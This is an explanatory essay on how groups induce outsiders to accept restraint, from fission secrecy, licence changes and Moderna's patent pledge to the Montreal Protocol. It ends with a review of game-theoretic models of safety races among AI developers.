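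In 2019 Rothschild Patent Imaging sued the GNOME Foundation, a charity that supports free desktop software, over a photo organizer. Rothschild made no products, so GNOME could not threaten its sales with a patent countersuit. But Rothschild could lose the patent and any future income from licensing it. GNOME raised over $150,000 from donors and challenged the patent's validity. In 2020 Rothschild dropped the case and promised not to assert its patents against any software under a recognized open-source licence.

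### Software companies and the cloud

Elastic gave away Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data, under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use the code in a closed product. The company earned money from support and extra features. Amazon then began to sell Elasticsearch as a service on its own computers, competing with Elastic, which had written most of the program. The licence allowed this. In early 2021 Elastic moved new versions to two stricter licences. One forbade selling the program as a hosted service, and the other required anyone who did so to publish the code for the entire service.

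But a company cannot take back code it has already released under an open licence, just as an AI developer cannot recall a model's parameters after others have downloaded them. Amazon took the last version of Elasticsearch released under the old licence and continued it as a separate project, OpenSearch. Amazon had been accused of free-riding, but it was now maintaining a version that anyone could use, while Elastic's new versions no longer met the usual definition of open source.

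Redis, which makes a popular database of the same name, did much the same in March 2024, and its rivals responded faster. Within about a week the Linux Foundation announced a continuation called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Employees of Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba had been among the main developers of Redis, so the change of licence drove away contributors as well as resellers.

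Both companies later added the Affero licence as an option, Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, said the earlier change had worked, because Amazon was now committed to its own version and customers no longer confused the two. He may be right, but Elastic had also gained a permanent competitor. The Affero licence lets a cloud company sell the program but makes it share its changes. If Elastic had started with that licence, Amazon could not have built a closed service on altered Elasticsearch code, but the program might have spread more slowly, because many businesses avoid the licence.

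### Moderna's promise

A company can also promise not to enforce its patents, even if it licenses them to nobody. In October 2020 Moderna said that, while the pandemic lasted, it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight it. Moderna did not say who would decide when the pandemic was over. It gave up little at first, because few other companies could make a messenger-RNA vaccine and it kept its manufacturing methods secret.

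Moderna narrowed its promise not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents on 7 March 2022. It would still never enforce them against vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries, but it said supply was no longer a problem elsewhere and that it expected companies there to respect its rights. That August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, which had made no such pledge, over their jointly developed vaccine. It did not claim damages for sales before the March change.

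Pfizer and BioNTech argued that Moderna's 2020 pledge protected them. In July 2024 the High Court in London ruled that the pledge gave them no defence for what they did after 7 March 2022, and that they had infringed one of the two patents in dispute. The Court of Appeal upheld that patent in August 2025. A court in Düsseldorf had also ruled for Moderna in March 2025. That same month, the US patent office's appeal board found two of Moderna's patents invalid, before any American court had ruled on the pledge.

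Pfizer and BioNTech had started work on their vaccine months before the pledge, so they can hardly have relied on it. A company that relied on it to build a factory supplying a wealthy country would have had only 17 months before it needed a licence. Moderna could have tied the promise to something outside its control, such as the World Health Organization's declaration of a global health emergency, which lasted until May 2023. An open-source licence avoids the problem by covering each released version permanently, which is why Amazon could keep using the versions of Elasticsearch already released under one.

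The pledge did not cover know-how. In early 2022 Afrigen, a company in Cape Town working with the World Health Organization, produced its own version of Moderna's vaccine from published information after Moderna declined to help. Seventy years earlier, Glaxo had been able to buy that kind of help from Merck.

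## Who can make an outsider pay

A licence can restrain an outsider who wants to use something the group owns. In 1939 a few physicists wanted laboratories in several countries to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. This was harder to achieve, because any well-equipped laboratory could do that research without their permission.

### Szilard's first attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938, scientists discovered that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he had patented his ideas in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. The patent was his only way to control how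 people used them, but British physicists suspected he wanted money.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong group in Paris. He said physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and he would send a cable if they agreed to. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie that his own group was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

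Fermi's group had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy, but he went along with the majority and asked *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. When he heard about the French article, he saw no point in waiting. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot-Curie would have to join them, since they could read his results and he could not read theirs. Withholding results was the only penalty they could threaten him with, and they would have lost the credit for their own discoveries by doing it.

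At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

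Joliot-Curie refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, attributes this to a single letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart gives several reasons. The French believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and wanted to be first because discoveries would help them raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written.

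In the coordination game, the obstacle is doubt about whether others will join, and a letter from Fermi could have reduced that doubt. The letter would have done less to weaken the financial incentive to publish, because a laboratory that published while the others kept quiet would have found it even easier to be first.

In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy. A single refusal ended the plan, because the Columbia group released its papers too.

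### Why the second attempt worked

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked a government committee on uranium to intervene. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

A few already did. Szilard held back a paper on how a reactor might work. Fermi had helped measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It absorbs hardly any, so it could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result quiet, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon for a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

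Asking authors one at a time left gaps. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson describing the first step towards making plutonium. They published it because they had failed to see that their work had anything to do with fission, not because they rejected secrecy.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin and a member of a National Research Council committee, closed the gap by asking journal editors to send him every paper related to fission before printing it. His group let the harmless papers through and circulated the others among a limited number of researchers. Authors could expect to publish eventually, with the original date and a note praising their public spirit. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, and Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Within a few weeks of writing to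 the editors, Breit controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

The war had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. But Breit's method was also better, because he needed the consent of a few editors instead of every laboratory, and he wrote on behalf of a national body. He did not need Joliot-Curie's agreement, because the French had already stopped publishing. The war probably explains why the editors agreed, but it had not stopped McMillan and Abelson from publishing, which a check at the journal might have done.

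The journals had power over American physicists, who wanted to publish. They could deny a German physicist American results, and the carbon measurement suggests that this sometimes mattered, but they could not stop him from doing his own experiments with his government's money. Withholding papers also gave Soviet physicists a clue. In 1940 they noticed that well-known American names had vanished from the journals, and guessed why.

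### Asilomar and other attempts at self-governance

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) reports Jia Yuan Loke's search for similar episodes during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Loke started with 20 leads from internet searches, books and colleagues, and spent an hour or two on each. Loke scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. Seven seemed somewhat similar to AI development, and Loke dropped one for lack of information.

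Loke rates two of the remaining six as the most successful: the physicists' effort of 1939 and 1940, and the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biology journals that tried to restrict publication of dangerous research between 2001 and 2011 had low to moderate success. Efforts in nanotechnology and among synthetic biologists failed. In the sixth case, companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen their customers.

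Five things seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- a risk that people could easily picture
- a government that looked ready to step in
- a small field
- support from gatekeepers
- support from well-known scientists

The most successful efforts had all or nearly all of these, though no government was threatening the physicists with regulation. Loke acknowledges that this proves little, because the ratings are highly subjective, there are only six cases, several of them from biology, and it was hard to tell how much each factor mattered. The study is also about what gets restraint started, not what happens when somebody refuses to take part.

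In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that the results could be hazardous. With the help of journals, they called for a pause in the research and then for a conference to agree on rules, which was held at Asilomar in California. They wanted to avoid regulation by people outside the field. Prominent biologists such as Paul Berg and David Baltimore supported the conference's recommendations, but James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who were just as prominent, voted against them.

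A few prominent biologists could have undermined a rule that depended on goodwill. But the US National Institutes of Health made the recommendations a condition of its grants, so even scientists who had voted against them had to comply to keep their funding. The public genome project enforced its data rule the same way. Such a condition does not bind a company that pays for its own research or a foreign laboratory with other funding.

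In the DNA industry, customers helped enforce the screening of orders. Four companies held 80% of the market, and large pharmaceutical firms, which bought a lot of DNA and had reputations to protect, pressed their suppliers to screen. American physicians had failed to put similar pressure on Bayer because they needed its drugs, whereas a drug company could buy its DNA from another supplier. But a DNA maker that sold only to less careful customers would not have felt this pressure.

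### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to manage without either kind of pressure. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes with over 100 management practices. Members had to adopt the codes but set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

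King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated the pollution expected from a plant of a given size and line of business. A plant that emitted more than expected counted as dirty. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

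Firms that polluted heavily for their industry were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than other firms, and in the simpler analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they advise caution about saying that the programme made members worse. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left partway through.

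Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that the firms that joined may have been the ones that found pollution hardest to cut. To allow for this, they predicted each plant's membership partly from the circumstances of its owner's other plants, such as whether the law already required those plants to clean up. They still found no reduction in pollution among members between 1988 and 2001, though there is some evidence that membership substantially reduced accidents over the same period.

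The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, and mainly non-members sped up their reductions after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms that had stayed out. If so, it unintentionally put more pressure on outsiders than on its own members.

Outsiders also benefited from Responsible Care. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others once the program existed. A firm could share in the industry's better reputation without joining, but *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) found evidence that firms took part to keep up something that helped the whole industry, not to gain a benefit reserved for members. Large chemical companies may have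 had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they were willing to maintain the program even though outsiders benefited too.

### What outside certification added

King and Lenox concluded that such codes probably need penalties and well-informed outside inspectors. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own inspection body, which twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

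The chemical association overhauled its programme in 2002 and made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

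This is some evidence against the view that the programme's main problem was a lack of inspectors. One possible explanation is that auditors can check only what a code requires, and the original codes set no limits on emissions. Certification also has no effect on a company that never joins, unless its customers insist on it.

Law reached those companies better, because every chemical plant in the country had to obey it, whether or not its owner belonged to the association. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reports that the association overhauled the programme partly because regulation had caught up. By 2002 only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements, down from 87% in the programme's early days.

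### Closing a market to non-members

No single country's laws could have protected the ozone layer, because ozone-destroying chemicals do the same damage wherever a factory releases them. A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 could have benefited from the layer's recovery without contributing to it, and attracted the factories that members were closing.

The treaty therefore made it costly to stay out. The original text of *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Bans on products containing the chemicals were to follow, and members could no longer subsidize exports of equipment for making them. A later version, also published by UNEP, required every member to stop selling the chemicals to non-members from 1993.

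Even before that amendment, members had a reason not to supply outsiders. The treaty limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country with a limit of 100 could make 120 and export 20. But from 1993, the original rules did not let a country subtract exports to non-members, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). If the country sold those 20 to a non-member, its consumption would count as 120, 20 over its limit. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers to join.

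A country could stay out of the treaty and still avoid the trade bans if it proved that it met the treaty's limits.

Barrett's ten-country example, described earlier, shows how this changes the decision to stay out. Suppose every member refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal leaves an outsider 1,500 worse off.

| Members already in the treaty | Outsider's payoff without trade measures | Outsider's payoff with them | Payoff if it joins |
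|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,200 | 1,700 | 5,600 |
| 9 | 32,600 | 19,100 | 20,000 |

A country is now better off joining whether the treaty has three members or nine. The temptation to free-ride still grows as others join, but so does the penalty, because an outsider has fewer countries left to trade with. The example leaves out what members lose by refusing to trade with outsiders, though they lose nothing if every country joins, because no outsiders remain.

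India, the best-known country to change its mind, first resisted the treaty and planned to expand its production of the chemicals. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the phase-out. It is hard to separate the effect of the trade measures from that of the money. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty.

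The trade bans shut non-members out of a large market, since the United States alone used a third of the world's CFCs, the main group of controlled chemicals. The bans were also unusually easy for members to bear, because substitutes were on the way and members could do without an outsider's chemicals. DuPont, the main American producer, had said in 1986 that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives.

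According to Brack's history of the trade measures, negotiators later disagreed about what they were for. Some stressed getting countries to join, and others stressed keeping the industry from moving to non-members. The difference matters because, as Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, a border tax that cancels out a non-member's cost advantage protects the members' factories, but the non-member still free-rides. To make it join, the penalty has to hurt more than joining would.

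The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable trade measures, so the United States faced no trade penalty when it decided to stay out. Canada and Japan worried about losing industry to American competitors and demanded easier terms before they would ratify, and the countries that joined ended up weakening their own commitments.

### Which outsiders each penalty reaches

As with the chefs' disapproval, each penalty reaches only an outsider who wants something from the group or its allies.

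| Penalty | What the outsider has to want | Does it reach a foreign outsider? | Does it reach a rich one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals refuse to publish | Credit, or the group's results | Yes, if it wants either | Less, if it can do its own research |
| Customers refuse to buy | Sales to those customers | Yes | Yes, unless customers need its product |
| Auditors refuse to certify | A certificate that buyers or regulators care about | Only if its own buyers or regulators ask for one | Same |
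| Countries close their markets | Exports to those countries, or supplies from them | Yes | Yes, if the markets are big enough |
| A government passes a law | To operate in that country | Not while it stays abroad | Yes |

Money helps an outsider most against the penalties that scientists control. A company that funds its own laboratory can manage without grants or journal articles, and may prefer to keep its results secret anyway. Money helps less when a firm has lost its customers. Even the United States has given way to a threat of lost sales. Barrett recounts that in 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the coming presidential election. The United States withdrew its own illegal tariffs on steel before the European tariffs took effect.

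Countries can penalize a foreign outsider by closing their markets to it, because they only have to enforce the ban at home. Each member of the Montreal Protocol passed laws binding its own importers and exporters, and producers outside the treaty lost that trade. A law against making or publishing something does not put the same pressure on outsiders. In 1946 the United States put its secrecy about nuclear research into law, but the law did not bind the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb three years later.

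Firms can seldom shut a rival out of a market by themselves, and a group of firms that wants to exclude a foreign rival usually has to persuade its customers or a government to do it. An individual buyer can choose another supplier, as the drug companies could with DNA, but competitors who agree to punish a rival risk breaking antitrust law. King and Lenox give this risk as one reason why the chemical association had so little control over even its own members.

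## Game-theoretic models of safety commitments among AI developers

An AI company usually cannot pressure a rival to slow down by denying it access to journals, customers or foreign markets. Economists and computer scientists have therefore asked when developers would choose caution out of self-interest, and what happens if one refuses.

Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that if the first AI company to market earns the most, each has a reason to cut its safety work when a rival does, because careful testing takes time and money. All of them can then end up with riskier systems than they wanted. Drug companies also gain from speed, but regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. Askell and colleagues think AI companies face weaker penalties for the harm they cause.

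They list five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate, meaning to keep its safety work at an acceptable level:

- High trust: it thinks the other company will probably cooperate.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if both cooperate.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it cooperates alone.
- Low advantage: it gains little by cutting corners while the other cooperates.
- Shared downside: it does badly if neither cooperates.

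As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earlier, a company earns R if both cooperate, S if it cooperates alone, T if only its rival does, and P if neither does. If the company puts the chance that its rival will cooperate at q, it should cooperate when

qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P

If a rival is certain not to restrain itself (q = 0), a company should hold back only if its payoff from restraining alone (S) exceeds its payoff when neither restrains (P). The only factors that still matter are low exposure, which means the company loses little by restraining alone, and shared downside, which means both are harmed when neither restrains. Later models differ on whether S can exceed P.

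Askell and colleagues think single-round games make cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly. But if AI progressed so fast that one company could suddenly pull far ahead, the race would be more like a single round. Companies also have more to gain from cutting corners on safety when they are close together in the race.

### A race in which only the careless pay

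Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, use a simplified version of a race model from *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers compete to dominate some field with AI. In each round, a developer can play SAFE, which costs c and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, s. They split the round's market income, b, in proportion to their speeds. If b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5, a developer earns:

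| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays SAFE** | −c + b/2 = 1 | −c + b/(s + 1) = 0.6 |
| **Plays UNSAFE** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

So far this is a Deadlock, because UNSAFE pays more whatever the rival does and two UNSAFE developers earn more than two SAFE ones.

The ranking changes once the model includes a prize and a danger. The race takes W rounds on average at SAFE speed, and the winner gets a prize, B, which the developers split if they tie. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The average payoffs per round are then:

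| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Always SAFE** | B/(2W) − c + b/2 | −c + b/(s + 1) |
| **Always UNSAFE** | (1 − r)[sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − r)[sB/(2W) + b/2] |

An UNSAFE developer finishes in fewer rounds, so the prize is worth s times as much to it per round. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, two SAFE developers earn 51 each, and a SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one still earns 0.6. The other two payoffs depend on the risk:

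| Risk of disaster | UNSAFE against SAFE | Both UNSAFE | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121.9 | 61.6 | Deadlock |
| 50% | 76.2 | 38.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 45.7 | 23.1 | Coordination game |
| 90% | 15.2 | 7.7 | Coordination game |

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of about 34% and a coordination game at about 67%. Han and colleagues study a population of developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. But even in the coordination game, SAFE play prevails only above a risk of 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%, because a SAFE developer earns almost nothing when it meets an UNSAFE one.

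Against an outsider that always plays UNSAFE, a developer gets 0.6 by staying SAFE and 77(1 − r) by joining in, so it should stay SAFE only if the risk is above 99%. The threshold is this high because the payoffs oddly deny the SAFE developer the prize when the UNSAFE one has a disaster. If the SAFE developer could then finish the race and collect the prize, worth 100 a round, staying SAFE would be the better choice at risks above roughly 43%. A careful company's prospects therefore depend a good deal on whether it could take over the market after a reckless rival's accident.

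Retaliation can sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it did not improve safety when Han and colleagues added developers who start SAFE and then copy their rival's last move. A likely reason is that an UNSAFE rival gets ahead in the first round and stays ahead, because both then move at the same speed.

Han and colleagues also let SAFE developers slow an UNSAFE rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it, though doing so slows the SAFE developers too. If the prize is large, punishment severe enough to halt both developers makes SAFE play win whenever the risk of disaster is above about a third. Below that, they regard punishment as over-regulation, because both developers would earn more by taking the risk. But this counts only the developers' earnings. A 30% chance of disaster would look much worse if the payoffs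 included harm to other people.

### Punishing only those who signed

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before the race, the two developers can agree to play SAFE. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and only a signatory that breaks it faces punishment, from its partner or an outside institution.

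Developers can follow five strategies. Some sign the commitment, keep it and punish signatories who break it. Others sign and keep it but do not punish. A third group signs and then plays UNSAFE. The last two groups refuse to sign, and one plays SAFE while the other plays UNSAFE. Developers in the first two groups play UNSAFE if the other developer will not sign.

Outsiders take over when the risk of disaster is low. Signatories who punish cheats take over at intermediate risk, in the lower part of the range where developers would be better off playing SAFE but tend to play UNSAFE. At higher risk, developers who play SAFE without signing do best.

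The payoffs above explain how outsiders fare if signing lowers a developer's payoff only slightly. At a risk of 50%, an outsider that meets a signatory earns 38.5, because the signatory plays UNSAFE too. Two signatories who meet earn 51 each, so signatories do better on average and others copy them. At a risk of 20%, two UNSAFE developers earn 61.6 each, more than the 51 each that two signatories earn, so outsiders prevail.

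In this model, a conditional commitment, which holds only if rivals behave in a stated way, protects developers from outsiders at intermediate risk. The outsider loses there even though no one punishes it, because signatories will not race safely with it, much as a free-rider loses when a group stops sharing its know-how with non-members. A unilateral commitment, which holds whatever rivals do, would reward the outsider. A developer that always played SAFE would earn 0.6, and the outsider would earn 76.2.

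Punishment still matters against cheats. If punishing a cheat slows the signatory as much as it slows the cheat, some cheats survive.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers race in pairs. A signatory can be SAFE in a race with another signatory and UNSAFE in a separate race with an outsider. If all three are in the same race, the signatories have to build their systems one way for both rivals, so they either stay SAFE and let the outsider win or play UNSAFE and give up the benefit of having signed. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more players but leave group commitments to future work. Their expectation seems doubtful for a race in which one firm refuses to sign.

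### When one reckless developer endangers everyone

In Han's model, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, instead assumes that a disaster harms both sides. It models two identical countries, each directing its own companies. Exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk.

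Two countries race, with first place worth A and second place worth B. At the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other, at baseline pace, wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a disaster loss, c. Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c and a coordination game if it is less.

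Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain from accelerating is 2:

| A country's payoff if | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It alone accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

A high disaster cost deters a country from starting a race but not from joining one. If the rival accelerates, the country's payoff in both columns is 2 higher if it accelerates too than if it stays at baseline. This difference is the same however large c is, because the country bears that cost either way.

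Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, with some income in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is probably far off and the baseline pace earns more in the meantime. In the example with c at 1, if there is a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive in a given round, the baseline pace has to earn about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would for cooperation to last. At 50%, it has to earn 1 more. But in Han's numbers the UNSAFE developer earns more in every round, and if AI companies are like that, a longer wait for AGI does not make cooperation easier to sustain.

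*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that developers deciding when to deploy a system will race however large the potential catastrophe, because it would harm winner and loser equally and so doesn't affect which position is better. Formulas in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) show how this works. Suppose that entering costs the first developer 1, the system has an even chance of being safe, each developer would lose 10 in a disaster, and the second developer gets a fifth of the value. Deploying first is better than deploying second once the technology is worth more than about 3.3, but the first developer can expect a profit only if it is worth more than 15. Between those values, each developer would rather be first than second, even though deploying means an expected loss. A worse disaster would raise the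 15 threshold but leave the 3.3 threshold unchanged.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models any number of developers, who may differ in how much they want to win. Each decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level they trigger a catastrophe for everyone, so the risk depends only on the least restricted system. A developer that is more careful than the least careful one lowers its own chance of winning without making anybody safer. All developers therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, and the levels of caution that can last depend only on the most reckless developer's preferences.

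If the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, Polborn's formula for the probability of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

where N is the number of developers and π is what winning is worth to the most reckless of them, compared with a loss of 1 in a catastrophe. The last quantity, α, measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful system. With two developers, a π of 0.1 and an α of 3, the probability is 6.7%. If α is 30, so that a slight edge nearly always wins, it is 42%, although neither developer values winning at more than a tenth of what it would lose. A lone developer would take no risk at all.

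### When caution pays even if a rival races

In both the RAND model and Polborn's, a developer gains nothing by being more careful than its rival, because the rival has already created the whole danger. Abraham and colleagues note that their results could change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. In the example with c at 3, suppose a second accelerating country added another 3 to the disaster cost. Joining the race would still raise its expected prize by 2, but it would also raise the disaster cost by 3, so the country should stay at baseline. Whether a company should show restraint against an outsider therefore depends on how much danger its own racing would add.

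In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable system exceeds a safety threshold, which represents what safety research can handle and rises steadily. The leading firm can reduce the danger on its own by pausing, which lets the threshold catch up, at least until a rival overtakes the leader.

The result depends on the disaster rate that racing would bring. In one example, safety advances half as fast as capabilities can, and a firm gains twice as much from its own progress as it loses from its rival's. If the rate is below 0.5 (in the example's units), joint restraint cannot last when the firms start equal on the threshold. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, a leader does better to hold back for a while even if its rival never will. At a rate of 0.9, a leader that holds back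 until such a rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, only about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing immediately.

This is the clearest case in which S can exceed P, but it applies only to the leading firm, because only that firm's system affects the danger. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of disaster. Firms that also cared about harm to others would restrain themselves more readily.

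### What some of the developers can do without the rest

Polborn does not model a pledge by part of the industry, but his payoffs can be used to estimate what one might achieve. With three equally cautious developers, π at 0.1 and α at 3, the risk without a pledge is 6.1%, and each developer has a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If two of them bind themselves to a level of caution that would cut the risk to 3% if all three adopted it, the third does best by choosing a risk of about 5.2%. It can be slightly more careful than before and still raise its chance of winning to about 73%. The two that pledged cut the risk by less than one percentage point and are worse off than before, because they give up most of their chance of winning.

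*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three frontier developers, companies whose AI is at or near the highest current capability. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. In the main example, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits all three, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. If only one developer follows the rule, the others slow down too, but not as much, and the risk falls by much less.

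Gan attributes most of the racing to the contest for commercial leadership. At the racing pace, another month of delay would considerably reduce the total danger. Developers are impatient, and each counts only its own third of the danger it adds, but together these explain less than a tenth of the reluctance to accept that month. However, Gan set the strength of the contest to make the developers choose a pace taken from an outside scenario, so the contest accounts for whatever the other causes leave unexplained. If the 18-month figure were below about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce the assumed behaviour.

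In this model, safety research does not substitute for a limit on speed. Even if every developer had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety research, racing would still carry a 54% chance of catastrophe. Publishing would do more. If every developer gave up exclusivity and released its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan warns that real developers publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

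### Hidden progress

Most of these models assume that rivals can observe each other's actions. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival learns of new systems only after a delay. If safety advances half as fast as capabilities can, a one-year delay lets a firm race secretly to a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes agreements between pairs of developers who check each other. Violations should be easier to notice when there are few developers, though each pair still has to pay for its own checks.

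Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long two countries could trust each other to pause. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If only the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has fewer ideas left to borrow as the gap closes. A leader can use this estimate to decide how long to wait, though it does not stop an outsider from continuing.

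If both countries pause, they keep acquiring chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that secretly restarted would catch up. In Gan's illustrative example, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up after a two-year pause. Detecting a secret restart in time becomes too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, so the agreement can last until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32, and doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

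### Laggards and newcomers

Models are easier to solve when the players are identical, but an outsider often starts from a different position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The finding comes from exploratory analysis, and each player risked only its own earnings, but it fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a developer that is behind may cut corners to catch up. In Gan's two-country model, some limits on the leader alone make its own systems safer but increase the danger to the world, because they slow the leader late in the race and let the follower catch up when its systems are very capable.

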